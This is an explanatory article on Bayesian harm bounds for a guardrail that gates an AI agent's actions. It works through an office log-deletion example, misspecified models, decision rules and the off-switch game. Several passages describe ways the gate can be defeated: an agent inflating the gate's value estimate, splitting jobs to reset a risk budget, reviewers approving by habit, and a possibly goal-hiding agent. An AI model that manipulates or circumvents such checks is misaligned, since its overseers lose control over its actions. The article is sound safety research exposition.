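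In the office, a third of folders have no backup and people need one in five, so the hypothesis "no backup, logs needed" had a prior probability of about 0.067. The success mark and the worker's restore of an old log have lowered its probability to 0.02. If the hypothesis is true, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior will never fall below 0.0033.

No better limit is possible in general. The researchers construct a case in which the first observation is misleading with probability δ and cuts the true hypothesis's posterior probability to roughly δ times its prior. After that, the true hypothesis and its rival predict the same coin flips, so the true one never recovers. An office would be in a similar position if its backup console wrongly showed that a backup had succeeded and nobody ever tested a restore.

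### The credible set

The gate can use this result to choose which hypotheses to consider. It ranks them from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a running total of the posteriors. A hypothesis belongs to the *credible set* if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including its own.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Predicted probability of harm |
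|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, logs not needed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup, logs needed | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 |
| No backup, logs not needed | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0 |
| No backup, logs needed | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1 |

The gate then uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis in the set as its bound. With α = 0.01, all four hypotheses are in the set, the bound is 1, and the gate blocks the deletion. With α = 0.05, the two hypotheses in which no backup exists drop out, the bound is 0, and the gate allows the deletion.

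The theorem says that if α < δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | h*, a) ≤ the highest P(harm | h, a) among hypotheses h in the credible set

for every action and at every point in time. It follows directly from the previous result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ × P(h*), which is more than α. The running total is never more than 1, so the true hypothesis stays in the set, and the highest prediction in the set can't be lower than its own.

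With δ = 0.05, the bound has at most a 5% chance of ever failing, even if the gate checks thousands of actions. But the theorem limits the probability of harm for each action separately, so small permitted risks can add up over many actions.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need a credible set. They divide the highest value of posterior times predicted harm by δ × P(h*). For the log folder with δ = 0.05, this gives 0.02/0.0033, or about 6. A probability can't be higher than 1, so the bound doesn't limit the chance of harm in this case.

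For any α between 0 and 1, the credible set is finite even if the list of hypotheses is infinite. Each member after the first multiplies the running total of posterior probability by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If α is 0.01 and the likeliest hypothesis has a posterior of 0.001, the set has at most 688 members.

### The price of the guarantee

The condition on α uses the prior of the true hypothesis, not its posterior. In the log folder example, the worrying hypothesis has a posterior of 0.02, but that doesn't make α = 0.01 safe. The hypothesis had a prior of 0.067, so α = 0.01 meets the condition only if δ is above 0.15. If the hypothesis is true, the theorem therefore guarantees the bound with a probability of only about 85%. With α = 0.05, which gives a bound of 0, that probability falls to about 25%. For a guarantee of 95%, α has to be below 0.0033.

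The theorem's limit can be much higher than the actual failure rate. Suppose the folder has no backup and people need the logs. With α = 0.01, the true hypothesis would drop out of the set only if the console wrongly showed a success mark (probability 0.08) and the worker left the old log in the archive (probability 0.2). The chance of both is 1.6%, compared with the theorem's limit of 15%. A builder who knows the likelihoods this well could calculate the failure rate directly, but the theorem also covers cases where that calculation is too difficult.

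The upper limit on α falls as the number of hypotheses grows. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions about the office give 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at first. With δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A hypothesis with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 could then block an action by itself. Ten more questions would lower the limit to about 1 in 21 million.

Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. The theorem applies only to a countable list of hypotheses, so a builder who is unsure how often a server fails would have to choose a list of possible failure rates. A finer list is more likely to include a rate close to the true one, but each rate gets a smaller prior, so α has to be smaller too.

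Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so its prior is also unknown. A builder can instead choose α using the smallest prior of any hypothesis the gate should protect against. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, no value of α satisfies the condition. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the paper, treats this as the main limitation of the result.

Whether the credible-set bound is worth its drawbacks depends on how far the builder trusts the prior. If the prior and likelihoods match how often things really happen, harm will follow about 2% of the deletions whose average predicted chance of harm is 0.02. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 could then use the average. The bound is for builders who don't trust the prior that far but are willing to assume that it gave the true model at least some minimum weight.

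### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. Their bandit has ten arms, each with a random selection of ten possible features. Each feature is worth either one point or nothing. The agent knows which features each arm has but has to learn which features are worth a point. The reward is the arm's total points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

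Each of ten features may or may not count, which gives 1,024 hypotheses. The agent starts with equal weights on all of them and, after each reward, calculates the new weights exactly. It chooses arms using a softmax rule, which picks at random but favours arms with higher expected rewards.

If a reward is higher than the best arm's average reward, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. Pulling the best arm causes an explosion half the time, compared with about 16% of the time for an arm whose average reward is one point lower and about 2% for an arm whose average is two points lower. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the agent dies or the guardrail rejects every arm.

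The researchers compared four guardrails. Each rejects an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion is above a threshold C.

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The probability under the true hypothesis |
| Averaging | The average over all hypotheses, weighted by posterior |
| Independent-data rule | The prediction of the hypothesis with the highest posterior × harm |
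| Credible-set rule | The highest prediction in the credible set |

They ran 10,000 episodes for different values of C and recorded the average reward and the number of deaths. The cheating guardrail had no deaths when C was small enough, but its death rate was moderately high at C = 0.1, even though its estimates were perfect. That threshold permits arms that explode about 2% of the time, and an agent that pulled such an arm 25 times would die in about 44% of episodes. The averaging guardrail also had no deaths when C was small, but had some when C was larger.

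The independent-data rule has no guarantee in this experiment because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards and two hypotheses can predict the same rewards for all ten arms.

The credible-set rule usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions when α was large. This is partly because all 1,024 hypotheses start with equal weight. With α = 0.1, the set initially contains only ten of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, so the true hypothesis has about a 1% chance of being included.

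A smaller α adds hypotheses to the set, so the guardrail can only become stricter. Suppose the bandit explodes above 4 points and the agent has not yet pulled any arm. For an arm with three features, the average predicted chance of an explosion is 3%. A credible set that contains every hypothesis includes one in which all three features count, which predicts a 16% chance. With C = 0.1, the averaging guardrail allows the arm, but the credible-set rule rejects it. This caution can greatly reduce reward, because the guardrail rejects rewarding arms and may end the episode by rejecting all of them.

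The experiment supports the theory in a setting that meets its main assumptions. The true hypothesis was always among the agent's hypotheses, and the computer could calculate the posterior exactly. The researchers also drew the true hypothesis from the agent's uniform prior. This made the average predictions as well calibrated as possible, so the experiment can't show whether the credible-set rule protects better than averaging when the prior is poor.

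### From the bound to a working gate

The bound is part of Bengio's wider plan, Scientist AI. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail could also generate stress tests and flag dangerous cases during an agent's training. The plan leaves open whether such a guardrail would be enough if the agent hid its goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list six problems to solve before a gate could use their bounds.

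The gate can be overcautious, because the theorems stop it from underestimating harm but nothing stops it from greatly overestimating harm. Some simple hypotheses fit any amount of past data and still predict harm from a harmless action. For example, no record from the office can refute the hypothesis that an auditor will ask for these particular logs next year. The gate may also never learn that some actions are harmless, because it doesn't let them run. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops one possible remedy, which is to hand risky decisions to a trusted mentor.

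Computing the posterior is one of the remaining problems, and the researchers suggest using amortised inference and Monte Carlo methods. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that improving these estimates takes more computation but no new data, so the gate could become safer as computers improve. However, even the exact posterior may give the true hypothesis very little weight, and only more data can correct that.

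The credible set is harder to compute than an average. A gate can estimate an average from a modest random sample of hypotheses, but to find the highest prediction in the set, it has to find the specific hypothesis that produces it. If that hypothesis has a posterior of 0.00005, the gate would need about 60,000 random draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest searching for cautious hypotheses directly, with a sampler that increasingly favours those with high scores. Ending the search too early is dangerous because it can underestimate the highest prediction but never overestimate it. The gate could then allow actions it should refuse, and its output would not show that the search had missed anything.

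A full hypothesis about an office would also be too large to handle. People considering a risky decision tell a short story about what could go wrong, such as "the backup failed and the auditor needs the logs", instead of describing the whole world. The researchers hope to derive bounds that need only such partial explanations. These bounds might also allow a larger α. If only two of the ten questions about the office affect whether the deletion is harmful, the 1,024 hypotheses fall into four equally likely groups. Nobody has yet proved a theorem that would let the gate treat each group as one hypothesis, but with such a theorem the limit on α would rise from 0.00005 to 0.0125.

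The theorems also treat harm as an event that every hypothesis assigns a probability, but people state safety rules in ordinary language. Labelling enough examples by hand would be impractical, so Bengio proposes training a system to interpret sentences as events and to keep several interpretations when a sentence is ambiguous. If the credible set includes both the "anyone" and the "most people" interpretation of harm, the gate uses whichever gives the higher probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further. People choose a harmful event and describe it in words, and the predictor estimates its probability. The paper doesn't try to settle whether they have chosen the right event, which is a question of values.

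Finally, a neural network will only approximate the posterior, so the gate has to account for its errors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a safety margin. If the threshold is 0.05 and the network's estimate is at most 0.02 from the exact posterior probability, the gate should allow an action only if the estimate is below 0.03. The deletion, with an estimate of 0.02, would pass. If the error could be as large as 0.04, the estimate would have to be below 0.01, and the gate would block the deletion. It is hard to know how large the error can be. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues base their case for the network's accuracy on the assumption that large errors become rare as training continues. They acknowledge that the network may still be overconfident on unusual questions, and a question about deleting the only copy of something may be one of them.

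The same paper also offers a separate argument about errors that together serve a harmful goal. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of harm above a chosen limit, and proves that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. The researchers argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan usually requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a chatbot can damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 of its messages to each of them. If each misjudgement independently had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

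They argue that C should be small too, because the training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. But they can't calculate C or R directly, and the example assumes independence only for illustration. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior instead of the true hypothesis, so it doesn't cover hazards that the posterior misses. It also doesn't cover isolated, honest mistakes. In the log folder example, a single estimate that is too low could let the agent delete the only copy.

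## What happens when none of the models is true

The limits on the probability of harm hold only if the true hypothesis is on the gate's list and has a prior above zero, an assumption called *realisability*. A gate in a real office can't meet this condition exactly, so its builder needs to know how the posterior behaves when every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

### Why the true model can't be on the list

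The office contains the computer that runs the gate, so a complete model of the office would have to include the gate itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such a self-model would be as big as the whole system, leaving no room to represent the rest of the world.

A model can also change what it describes. In one example, someone maps the route of a road that is still under construction, and the construction team looks at the map and deliberately builds a different route, so the map will be wrong whatever it shows. A gate could have a similar effect if people and agents learn what it predicts and change their behaviour.

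Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that a learner can't write down a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. Two agents therefore can't both have perfect models of each other, because each would then contain a perfect model of itself. A commenter objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. For example, a learner can sometimes tell two functions apart with one well-chosen question, even if both are too hard to compute in general. One reply was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a set of hypotheses that is practical to specify, feasible to learn from and includes an exact description of the universe.

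That seems right, but it doesn't settle much by itself. Engineers often rely on inexact models, and a gate that checks an AI's actions before they run only has to predict harm accurately.

### Where the posterior goes instead

Even if none of its hypotheses is true, the gate will predict its observations almost as well as its best hypothesis does. The gate's combined prediction is a weighted sum over hypotheses, so it gives the evidence e a probability of at least P(h) × P(e | h) for every hypothesis h. If we score a prediction by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, the gate's total score is at most log₂(1/P(h)) worse than h's. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal prior probability, the difference is at most 10 bits, however much data arrives.

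According to Demski and Garrabrant, the posterior can still oscillate forever, the probabilities may not match real frequencies, and the gate may be wrong about hidden quantities and about causes. For example, it may be wrong about whether a backup exists (a hidden quantity) or what a deletion would do to it (a causal question).

For independent observations, Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by *relative entropy*, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(truth ‖ h). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much larger sets of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*.

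If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Both are equally wrong, but each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four. After 100 flips, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which leaves the learner favouring one of the two wrong hypotheses by more than a million to one.

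Even a single hypothesis that is closest to the truth can be badly wrong about harm, because relative entropy, the measure of closeness, is an average over everything the gate observes. Suppose hypothesis A predicts routine file edits perfectly but is badly wrong about deletions, with a divergence of 2 per deletion. Hypothesis B is right about deletions but slightly wrong about edits, with a divergence of 0.001 per edit. If one event in 10,000 is a deletion, the average divergence is 0.0002 for A and about 0.001 for B. After 10,000 events, the evidence will typically favour A by about 3,000 to 1.

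Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data still holds if the closest hypotheses replace the true one. The matching harm bound would then apply to the probability of harm that the closest hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis were A, the bound could be far below the true probability of harm from a deletion.

A learner's behavior is harder to predict when observations depend on earlier ones. Gelb describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it settles on a probability of one half, which is a tolerable approximation. But if one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, its prediction never settles. By the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome it has just been seeing, right before an even longer run of the opposite outcome.

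*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when the data are dependent. Some of these conditions concern both the prior and the process that generates the data, so a builder doesn't seem able to guarantee convergence just by choosing a good prior.

### When more data makes the gate surer but no safer

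In the log folder example, all four hypotheses treat any backup as separate from the original. Suppose the backup is really a synchronised copy, so deleting a folder also deletes its backup. The deletion then leaves no copy, and the probability of harm is 0.4, as it is with a backup on the same disk.

Suppose the gate runs more backup checks, each as reliable as the console's success mark and with independent errors. A check succeeds with probability 0.76 if there is a usable backup and 0.08 if there isn't, so each success multiplies the odds that there is one by 9.5.

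| Successful checks | Gate's probability of no backup | Predicted probability of harm | Correct probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0022 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

After the second check, a gate with a threshold of 0.01 allows the deletion. The credible-set rule doesn't prevent this, even with α = 0.003, which would be small enough for a 95% guarantee if one of the four hypotheses were true. The second check removes the only hypothesis that predicts harm from the set, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.

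The checks are accurate, because a copy exists and anyone could restore the logs from it until the deletion. The gate's error concerns an event that the checks never test.

Including the missing hypothesis would help even if no check could confirm it. Suppose the gate assigns a 5% probability that a usable backup is synchronised. Both kinds of backup pass the checks equally often, so that probability stays at 5% however many checks succeed, and the predicted probability of harm never falls below 0.02. To learn more, someone would have to delete a worthless test file and see whether it disappears from the backup.

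In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2015) study learners whose actions determine what they observe. In a steady state, such a learner believes the hypothesis that is closest to the truth in the situations its behaviour leads to. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that employers are more likely to fire her when new jobs are scarce. She becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. Beliefs can also stay wrong because the learner never tries the action that would correct them, as with a gate that only ever reads the backup status.

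### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen show that wrong hypotheses can cause problems even in simple linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their models used up to 50 inputs and assumed that random noise was equally large at every point. In the simulated data, about half the points had every value at zero and no noise, while the others were noisier than average. The best available model used four inputs and predicted the right average everywhere.

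Standard Bayesian updating put most of its weight on models with many more inputs, and its predictions were poor and overconfident. It recovered only with very large samples, and more slowly when the researchers allowed 100 inputs. The same method worked very well when the assumption about noise was correct. The researchers explain that a mixture of wrong models can give the observed data a higher probability than the best single model does. The mixture can then receive more weight under Bayes' rule even if it predicts averages badly.

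Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h)^η × P(h)

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 makes the learner ignore the data. A method called SafeBayes tries several values of η and keeps the one that best predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard updating when the models were wrong and only slightly worse when the models included the true one. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed.

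The researchers deliberately chose data that would cause problems, and they say further study is needed to determine whether real data often behave this way. The proof that SafeBayes converges also requires averaging over all past posteriors and limiting how strongly the hypotheses can disagree about any observation.

A lower learning rate wouldn't save the logs. With η = 0.5, the gate would need two successful checks to update as much as it now does after one, but it would end up just as confident. SafeBayes probably wouldn't lower η anyway, because it does so only when the posterior fails to concentrate. Here the posterior concentrates quickly and predicts the checks well.

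### Noticing that nothing fits

A builder might add a "none of these" hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant stress that Bayes' rule can update a hypothesis only if it gives a probability for each observation. "None of these" gives no probabilities, so the builder has to invent them. If it gives every check a 50% chance of success, ten successes reduce its odds relative to the hypothesis that the backup is usable by a factor of about 66, even though "none of these" is the only true hypothesis on the list.

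The builder could instead give the catch-all hypothesis a fixed weight of, say, 0.02 and treat it as predicting harm from every action. A gate with a threshold of 0.01 would then block every action, even opening a file. To allow some actions, the catch-all would have to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, which would again require the builder to know something about what the other hypotheses left out.

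The builder could also extend the earlier check for improbable behaviour to all of the gate's data, and stop the system if even the best hypothesis fits poorly. This works well for the fair coin. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, the chance of 55 or fewer heads in 100 flips would be below one in a million, so the test would reject the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

Such tests make the system somewhat less available, since the gate must refuse actions or call a person whenever one fails. They also produce false alarms. With 100 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one will fail 63% of the time even if the model is right.

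A test of fit can detect only errors that affect the data. The gate correctly predicts the results of the backup checks, so they would not expose the error. Deleting the test file would, because no hypothesis on the list allows a deletion to remove the backup copy.

### Sets of probabilities

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a mathematical framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. These sets, called *credal sets*, are like the ones that represent Knightian uncertainty. The gate could have a hypothesis that describes how reliable the backup checks are but makes no assumption about what a deletion does to the backup. The truth would fit this hypothesis even if nobody had thought of synchronisation.

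The agent scores each action by its lowest expected value over the set and picks the action with the highest score. For the log folder, the worst case is that the deletion destroys every copy, so the probability of harm is 0.4 and the gate blocks it.

Gelb illustrates the benefit with a bet in which an opponent picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes". A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to whether he is right, expects to gain 5 cents. But the opponent predicts his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way the opponent might choose, finds that any bet loses money on average in the worst case, and declines.

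The full theory adds two numbers to each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a plan with payoff f is then

lowest value of λ × E_μ[f] + b over the set

The offset records the value the plan would have had in situations that the observations have since ruled out. Without it, a worst-case agent could abandon a good plan halfway through.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a two-armed bandit (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). One arm gives a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

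| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times as high. The Bayesian agents had both kinds of world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests a bad prior and doesn't test what happens when every hypothesis is false. It also covers only tiny problems without sequences of decisions, and the regret still grows in proportion to time.

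Credal sets weaken the realisability assumption but don't remove it, because the truth must still lie inside one of the sets. Someone also has to decide how wide to make them. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the agent knew only that the first arm gave a reward 30–70% of the time and the second 40–80%. It always chose the second arm, and would have done so however often the first had given a reward, because a hostile mechanism could have been making the first arm look attractive.

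### Narrower domains

A builder can also limit the gate to a domain where people can validate the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating environment. An office gate, for example, could handle only deletions from one file server and refer every other action to a person.

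Validation is then practical. If engineers delete 300 test folders under realistic conditions and every backup copy survives, they can be 95% confident that a deletion removes the copy less than 1% of the time. If the probability that people need the logs is 0.4, the probability of harm from this cause is then below 0.004.

This result holds only while the server keeps working the same way, and an administrator who turned on synchronisation the next day would invalidate it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want it to be possible to monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system runs. For the file server, the gate could confirm before each deletion that the backup settings match those in the trials. The builder gives up generality, which is much of the reason for using an AI agent in an office.

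### The circularity objection

All these remedies require someone to judge whether the hypotheses, tests or limits are good enough. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this makes the harm bound circular. To know that the bound applies, a builder must check that at least one hypothesis models the world correctly in every respect that matters for harm. For a system that works in open-ended settings, that check amounts to solving the original safety problem. The paper adds that the bound has no approximate version that holds when realisability fails.

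That last point is too strong. Suppose hypothesis h is nearly right. Whatever has happened so far, its probabilities for the next observation are within ε of the true ones in total variation, and its probability of harm from action a is within d of the true one. The coupling argument used for rollouts shows that over T observations, h and the truth give any event probabilities that differ by at most Tε. If α is below δ × P(h), then with probability at least 1 − δ − Tε,

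true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the credible set + d

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.0001 and 500 observations, the guarantee weakens from 95% to 90%, so small errors do limited damage. In the log folder case, ε is zero for the backup checks, but if people need the logs, d is 1. The objection therefore still holds, but only for the model's predictions of harm. The builder has to check those, and past observations may provide no evidence about them.

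Bengio and colleagues hope to use partial explanations, which would mean that no single model has to describe the whole world correctly. The explanation missing from the gate is a single sentence, "deletions spread to the backup." Short explanations are easier to generate and check than whole models, but someone still has to think of the right one.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model needs only as much detail as the safety specification and the system's use require. A model for the log folder must predict whether a restorable copy survives, but it can ignore how the disks work or who reads the logs. This leaves much less to validate. But the builder still has to work out which details matter, and a synchronisation setting could easily look irrelevant.

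The most convincing reply is over-approximation, which means overstating the risk on purpose. It is easier to show that a model allows for too much than that it is exactly right. A builder could assume that a deletion may destroy every copy that any connected software can change. This assumption covers synchronisation, a shared disk and many faults that nobody has thought of. If the office also keeps a copy on write-once storage, the gate can approve the deletion, and the builder only has to verify that the storage is write-once and that people can restore the logs from it.

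This works for the logs because the answer depends only on whether one protected copy survives. But the harm from an email depends on how people respond to it, and a model that allowed for every possible response would make the gate refuse almost every message.

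## Deciding whether to allow, block or ask

A gate that refuses almost every message is of little use, so the decision rule has to weigh the downsides of refusing. The gate also has options between allowing an action and blocking it, such as testing the backup or asking a person.

### Four decision rules

The table applies four rules to the log folder. The last rule uses values as well as probabilities, so suppose that freeing the space has a value of 1 and losing logs that people need has a value of −100.

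| Rule | What the gate calculates | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | The average prediction, weighted by posterior | 0.02 | Allow if the threshold is 0.05, refuse if it is 0.01 |
| Worst plausible harm | The highest prediction in the credible set | 1, if the set includes all four hypotheses | Refuse |
| Quantile | The level that the predictions stay at or below with 95% posterior probability | 0 | Allow |
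| Expected utility | Benefit minus probability of harm times its cost | 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1 | Refuse |

Averaging works well if the posterior is accurate, but it can allow a dangerous deletion if the posterior is wrong, as in the synchronised backup example. It also doesn't account for how bad the harm would be.

The worst-case rule protects against wrong weights but refuses too many actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good. A smaller credible set makes the rule more permissive, but not necessarily better than averaging. In the exploding-bandit experiment, Bengio and colleagues found that the two rules performed similarly for intermediate values of α. The worst-case rule sometimes earned less reward and caused more deaths than averaging, and sometimes earned more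 reward and caused fewer deaths.

A quantile doesn't depend on how large the predictions beyond the chosen level are. For the same log folder, the gate allows the deletion at the 95% level but blocks it at 99%, where the quantile is 1. A common fix is to average the predictions over the worst 5% of the posterior, which gives 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 for this folder.

Expected utility accounts for the size of the harm and shows what a threshold implies about it. Allowing the deletion beats blocking it only if the probability of harm is below 1/100, so a threshold of 0.01 implies that the harm is 100 times as bad as the deletion is good, and a threshold of 0.05 implies that it is 20 times as bad. The rule fails when the values are wrong. If the agent gets the gate to value the space at 3, allowing the deletion scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the gate approves it. A much heavier penalty would prevent this, but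 a penalty of a million would also block any action worth 1, possibly including opening a file, if its chance of harm were more than one in a million.

### Checking before deciding

With the original values, allowing the deletion is worth −1 and blocking it is worth 0. Now suppose the gate can run a restore test that costs 0.1 and settles whether a usable backup exists. With probability 0.95 the test succeeds and the gate allows the deletion. Otherwise the gate blocks it. Checking first is therefore worth

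0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.85

The value of information here is 0.95, which is how much the test improves on the best decision without it. The test is worth running if its drawbacks total less than that. A gate that only compared 0.02 with a threshold of 0.05 would skip the test and allow the deletion.

A less reliable check is worth less. Repeating the earlier backup check and deleting only if it succeeds is worth about 0.47 with the same penalty for checking, mainly because that check fails for 24% of usable backups.

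The gate could also ask staff whether anyone needs the logs. If this also subtracts 0.1, asking alone is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Running the restore test first and asking only if it fails is worth 0.875 and interrupts people in only 5% of cases.

### From one action to a whole task

A risk threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole task. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93 of causing harm at least once, assuming the harms are independent. If all 25 harms depended on the same server failing, the probability could be as low as 0.1.

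It is often unclear how the harms are related, but the probability of at least one can never exceed the sum of their probabilities. To keep a 25-action task at or below 0.05, the gate could limit each action to 0.002. It could instead give the task a risk budget of 0.05 and subtract the predicted probability of harm from each action it allows. The log deletion would use 40% of that budget, leaving the rest for safer steps. Someone must also decide when the budget resets, because otherwise an agent could split one job into many tasks and get a new budget for each.

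### False alarms and reviewers

If 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful, a gate that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 2% of the rest will stop, on average, 9.5 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. So only about one in 22 stopped actions is harmful.

If a person reviews every stopped action, approving all of them without looking would be right more than 95% of the time, so it is easy to start approving by habit. If reviewers approve half of the harmful actions they see, 5.25 of the 10 will run, even though the gate flagged 9.5 of them. Anthropic found that its classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when clicking through permission prompts, which suggests that habitual approval is a real problem.

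When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers more than catching the last few harmful actions. If the catch rate rose to 100%, only one in 21 stopped actions would be harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% instead would raise that share to nearly one in three.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how severe the harms are. If every action is worth 1 unit, every harm does 100 units of damage and nobody reviews the refusals, the gate prevents 950 units of harm and gives up about 209 units of benefit. If each harm does only 20 units of damage, the gate prevents 190 units of harm, which is less than the benefit it gives up.

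### When refusing does harm

Blocking the deletion was worth 0 because nothing happened if the logs stayed. But if the disk is almost full, blocking is worth −3 because the payroll system will crash without more space, while allowing the deletion is worth −1. Checking first is still best, at 0.70, but if there is no time to check, the gate should allow a deletion it would normally refuse.

Refusing can also be dangerous halfway through a task. An agent moving a database may already have shut down the old server when the gate blocks the command that starts the new one. The gate should therefore simulate refusing as well as the action. If both exceed the threshold, the gate has to compare them or ask a person.

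### Why an agent might accept correction

So far, the agent has accepted every refusal and waited for every answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to do so. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either approves it or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and the robot tries to maximise U without knowing its value.

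A rational person approves the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of U with every negative value replaced by zero, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better option, acting at once or switching off. For the log folder, U is 1 with probability 0.98 and −99 with probability 0.02. Acting is worth −1, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for someone who knows the answer is worth 0.98. The person's decision is valuable because it carries information, as the restore test does. If the switch were flipped at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

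Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 0.95 − 5.9p, where p is the agent's probability of harm, and acting is worth 1 − 100p. At p = 0.02, waiting is still worth 0.83. Once p falls below about 0.0005, the agent does better by acting without asking. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

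advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person approves an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the person's decision is worthwhile if the robot is uncertain about U and the person's decisions follow U closely. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because neither condition holds.

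Later papers reach similar conclusions under weaker assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person communicate preferences first and finds that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

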